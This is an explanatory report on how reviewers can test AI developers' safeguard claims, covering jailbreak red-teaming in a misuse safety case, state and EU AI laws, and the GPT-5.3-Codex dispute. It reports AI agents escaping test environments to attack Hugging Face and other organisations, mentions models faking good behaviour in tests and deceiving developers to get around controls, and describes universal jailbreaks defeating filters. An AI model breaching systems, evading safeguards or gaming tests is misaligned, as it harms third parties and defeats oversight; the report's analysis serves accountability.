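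The rough test for the county's promises was whether the project could operate without the measure. Claude Fable 5 can operate without some of its safeguards, since Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models. The filters are therefore more like the marsh, which the project could operate without, than the piers, and a reviewer should treat them as a promise that the company has to go on keeping.

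The comparison is weakest for models with open weights. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it. Once a developer publishes them, users can download the model, remove the filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't monitor or recall those copies. To account for this, OpenAI's framework treats a release of weights as a change that can require a new review, and it calls for testing how far further training could extend the model's abilities. An open release also permanently raises the baseline against which later developers measure added risk, so their models count as adding less.

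Closed models carry a smaller version of the same risk, because someone may steal the weights. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without its safeguards. The refusals that Anthropic trained into the model might keep working for a while after a theft, but filters, account bans and monitoring would not, because they run on Anthropic's computers.

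## Testing an AI developer's safeguard claim

A reviewer can test an AI developer's safeguard claim in much the same way as the county's promise of a marsh, by asking about each of the five points on which mitigated findings have failed.

| Question | A good answer for the marsh | A good answer for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer specify it? | Fifteen acres storing at least 18 acre-feet | Whom it should stop, from doing what, and how reliably |
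| Is there evidence that it works? | A storage calculation and a similar marsh nearby | Results from skilled people who tried to get past it |
| Does anything bind the developer to it? | A permit condition | A law, or a policy that a law makes enforceable |
| Does anyone outside check? | A yearly survey by an independent engineer | Tests or audits by people the developer doesn't control |
| What happens if it is missing? | An order to dig more storage, or a penalty | A fine, restricted access or withdrawal of the model |

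Following this order saves work because nobody can test a safeguard that the developer hasn't described, and auditing a filter that doesn't work only confirms that the company installed it.

### Does the developer specify the safeguard?

Loose wording caused a dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for writing software. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. The group said this broke SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

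OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, as Fortune reported, and that it had tried to make this clear in the safety report it released with the model. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI may be right about what it intended, but outsiders could not tell from the framework whether the safeguards were required, and OpenAI was interpreting its own ambiguous wording.

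*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a better specification. Written by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and elsewhere, it presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, for an imaginary AI assistant. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include identity checks on new accounts, filters on both requests and answers, account bans, cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and retraining every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

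A reviewer can check each of those and see what the case leaves out. The case covers only lone novices, so a developer worried about a trained team or a government would need a separate one.

Some details have to stay private because a published list of filter rules would help people evade them. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sensibly lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details, but requires it to describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

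### Is there evidence that it works?

Instead of a refusal rate, Clymer and colleagues measure how long a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to the harm. The developer then pays a red team to try to break the safeguards and get useful answers to these requests, and plots how many each tester got answered against the time spent. The developer doesn't ban testers during the test, but tells them when it would have and adds the time it would take to get around a ban. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends the trend beyond the end of the test.

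The next stage turns time into harm. Experts estimate how many people would make an attempt each year (*a*), how much damage a success would do (*D*), how long people would persist, and the chance of success after a given time. They estimate that chance both for a world without the assistant and for one where it has no safeguards. Safeguards slow people down, so the developer adds the evasion time to the time each attempt would otherwise take. Expected yearly harm is then

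R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t* and *f(t)* describes how long people persist. The integral is simply the average chance of success. The added risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R without any assistant.

Suppose 20 people make an attempt each year and each successful attempt does 1,000 units of harm. Half give up after three months and half persist for a year. If evading the safeguards takes three months, the first group gets nothing useful from the assistant, and the second gets nine months of help instead of twelve.

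| | Success after 3 months | Success after 12 months | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 100 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 600 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 3% | 300 |

*All figures are invented.*

The safeguards cut the added harm from 500 units to 200, so a developer with a limit of 250 could release the model only with them. But the margin is only 50 units. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on any request, evading the safeguards takes almost no time and the added harm rises back toward 500.

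For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to continue after release, searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks as real attackers would. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to finish their attempts. The developer would not have that time to respond if an attacker could cause harm within a few days, a problem they leave for future work.

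The method lets a reviewer see which numbers to dispute, and several are expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose cautious values. In the example, raising the number of attempts from 20 to 40 a year would double the added harm to 400, and no red team can measure how many people will try. Like any claim about marginal risk, the result also depends on whether the world without the assistant is assumed to include rival models.

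The testers' incentives matter too. The safety case assumes that the company pays them well for breaking through the safeguards, gives them no shares, and doesn't train the model on their attacks beyond the fixes it ordinarily makes. It also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues thought models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, but a developer should check that again for each new model.

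Government testers can supply part of this evidence. The UK AI Security Institute wrote the five-step principles that the safety case builds on, and three of the safety case's co-authors work there. When the institute's testers break a safeguard, the result is strong evidence because they work outside the company and the time they took is known.

Failing to break a safeguard is weaker evidence than breaking it. If a small team fails within a few weeks, that doesn't rule out thousands of users succeeding over a year, and the result doesn't cover a filter that the developer changes after the test. Even a good result provides only one input to the calculation, the evasion time. The institute also works by agreement with the companies, so a developer has a say in which version the testers see and for how long, and the developer can release the model whatever they find.

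Testing itself depends on a safeguard, an isolated environment where a model can attempt an attack without reaching real systems. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached real systems from environments meant to be isolated. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

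These incidents show that a developer's belief that its tests are isolated is poor evidence that they are, although we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tests stayed contained. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents about three months after the earliest of its tests. A reviewer who reads that a company tested a model in isolation should ask who tried to find a way out of the test environment and whether anyone was monitoring for unauthorized traffic.

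### Does anything bind the developer to it?

The best record of what happened to the AI industry's voluntary promises covers eight commitments that the White House obtained from 16 companies, 15 in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect the weights and report on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on documents they had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole group settled disagreements.

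The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41. The worst result concerned the protection of model weights, for which eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The results section gives 22.9 percent for that average, but the company scores it describes fit 17.)

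A zero means that the researchers found no public proof. The company may still have kept its promise, just as a builder may have restored a wetland without documenting it in the project file. The companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Other scoring rules made the results look better. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them earned full marks because they made no models that generate either.

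The wording of the promises also limits the study. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76 percent of the 480 scores, partly because it was unclear what would satisfy a promise such as "empowering trust and safety teams". A company could also earn its point for testing models without showing that the tests had found anything. The study is therefore a rough measure of whether companies documented their promises, and a reviewer would need other evidence that the safeguards worked.

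A developer can also withdraw a promise before it falls due. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until version 3.0 dropped it on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the pledge had covered what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell short, so anyone who had relied on it needed to look at the policy again.

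Several laws now make some of these promises enforceable. The table compares these laws with the accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| | Applies from | Independent audit | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
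| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 for the main duties | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The European Commission can run its own evaluations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Promised | None |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Because these companies must comply with their own frameworks, a promise in one becomes enforceable, much as a promise in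 an environmental assessment does once the Corps writes it into a permit.

The condition is weak because the developer writes it and can change it. A company that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not require anyone to approve the change. Under the same rule, the county could cut its marsh from fifteen acres to five by publishing the new plan and a justification.

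SB 53 is stricter on marginal risk than the companies' own policies. It excludes risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form, but only from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude). A developer can therefore exclude a risk because the information is in a library book, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it.

New York and Illinois largely followed California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended New York law uses California's revenue threshold and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of the original ones. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Those rules could eventually require more detail than the statute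 does.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, directly imposes a duty to reduce risk. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate them, try to break them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can follow an official code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A developer that weakened its own policy would still have those duties, but they are general and leave a lot of room for argument about how much mitigation is enough.

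The White House accord resembles the 2023 commitments. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* described the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. The promise of an auditor is an improvement on 2023, when the White House set up no way to monitor the companies.

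### Does anyone outside check?

California requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk and to disclose how much they were involved with each model. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that they were barely involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Those summaries are exempt from the public records law, so neighbours and journalists can't compare them with the company's public statements.

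SB 53 also protects employees who manage these risks if they report a danger or a violation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. These provisions may be the most useful check in the law, because those employees know whether a filter was switched on.

New York dropped audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois went further than either state. Its SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law's text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from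 tying the fee to the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

The auditor must determine whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and assess its internal controls. That is mostly implementation monitoring. A company whose framework calls for a weak filter could pass every year by running it. An auditor with experience of breaking safeguards may report that the filter is weak, but the law requires a view only on compliance and controls.

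Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and will let the government credential some of them, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The laws don't require developers to have an audit, although having one may reduce a company's legal liability. An executive order nine days later brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside the companies.

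Supporters of this gradual approach have a reasonable argument. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also defends transparency as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But it concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

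### What happens if the safeguard is missing?

The most severe consequence is usually the one in the company's own framework. OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards before development of a Critical model can continue. After the Hugging Face attack, a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until Astra in September. Whether or not the earlier model met the criteria in July, the consequence depended on a judgement that only OpenAI could make.

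The state laws rely on fines. California's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, and bad publicity probably worries the companies more. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty in California or Illinois, and the Illinois law expressly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. People harmed by a missing safeguard would therefore have to sue under other laws, as the families downstream of the bypass might have to. The European Commission has stronger powers, because it can also require a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market.

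SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition of such an incident is narrow, and most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

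An intrusion into another company's computers can therefore go unreported if nobody is hurt and the damage is modest. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered this gap a mistake. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI then investigated.

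California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any enforcement action under SB 53 by mid-November 2026. This is weak evidence that developers behaved well, because the law was less than a year old and disputes over ambiguous frameworks are hard to win. On 18 November the state recommended new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Federal law could also narrow any of the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

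### The five questions applied to GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex is a good model to practise on because it was released on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and its release led to a public dispute about safeguards.

OpenAI specified its safeguards only in part. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI had named safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities, and enforcement informed by threat intelligence. A reviewer would also want a performance figure for each. The Midas Project found a bigger gap in OpenAI's framework, which did not make clear whether a High cyber rating alone required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

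To its credit, OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. The harm without mitigation may therefore have been lower than the label suggests. But this doesn't show whether the safeguards worked. Many of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's September test succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so an older OpenAI model shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt without its own test result.

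SB 53 bound OpenAI to its framework on the day of release. The law excuses a misleading statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI therefore has to argue that the framework did not require the disputed safeguards. Its reply implies that it did not believe the model had long-range autonomy, which is a testable claim.

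No law required an outsider to test the developer's safeguard claim. The Midas Project worked from published documents, and the Illinois audits that might settle such a question don't begin until 2028. The attorney general could investigate but would first have to decide what the framework meant.

If the safeguards were required and missing, OpenAI would face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A reviewer in February could reasonably have accepted that OpenAI had taken precautions against misuse of the model, but should not have credited any protection against misbehaviour by the model itself until OpenAI rewrote the ambiguous passage and published its evidence on autonomy.
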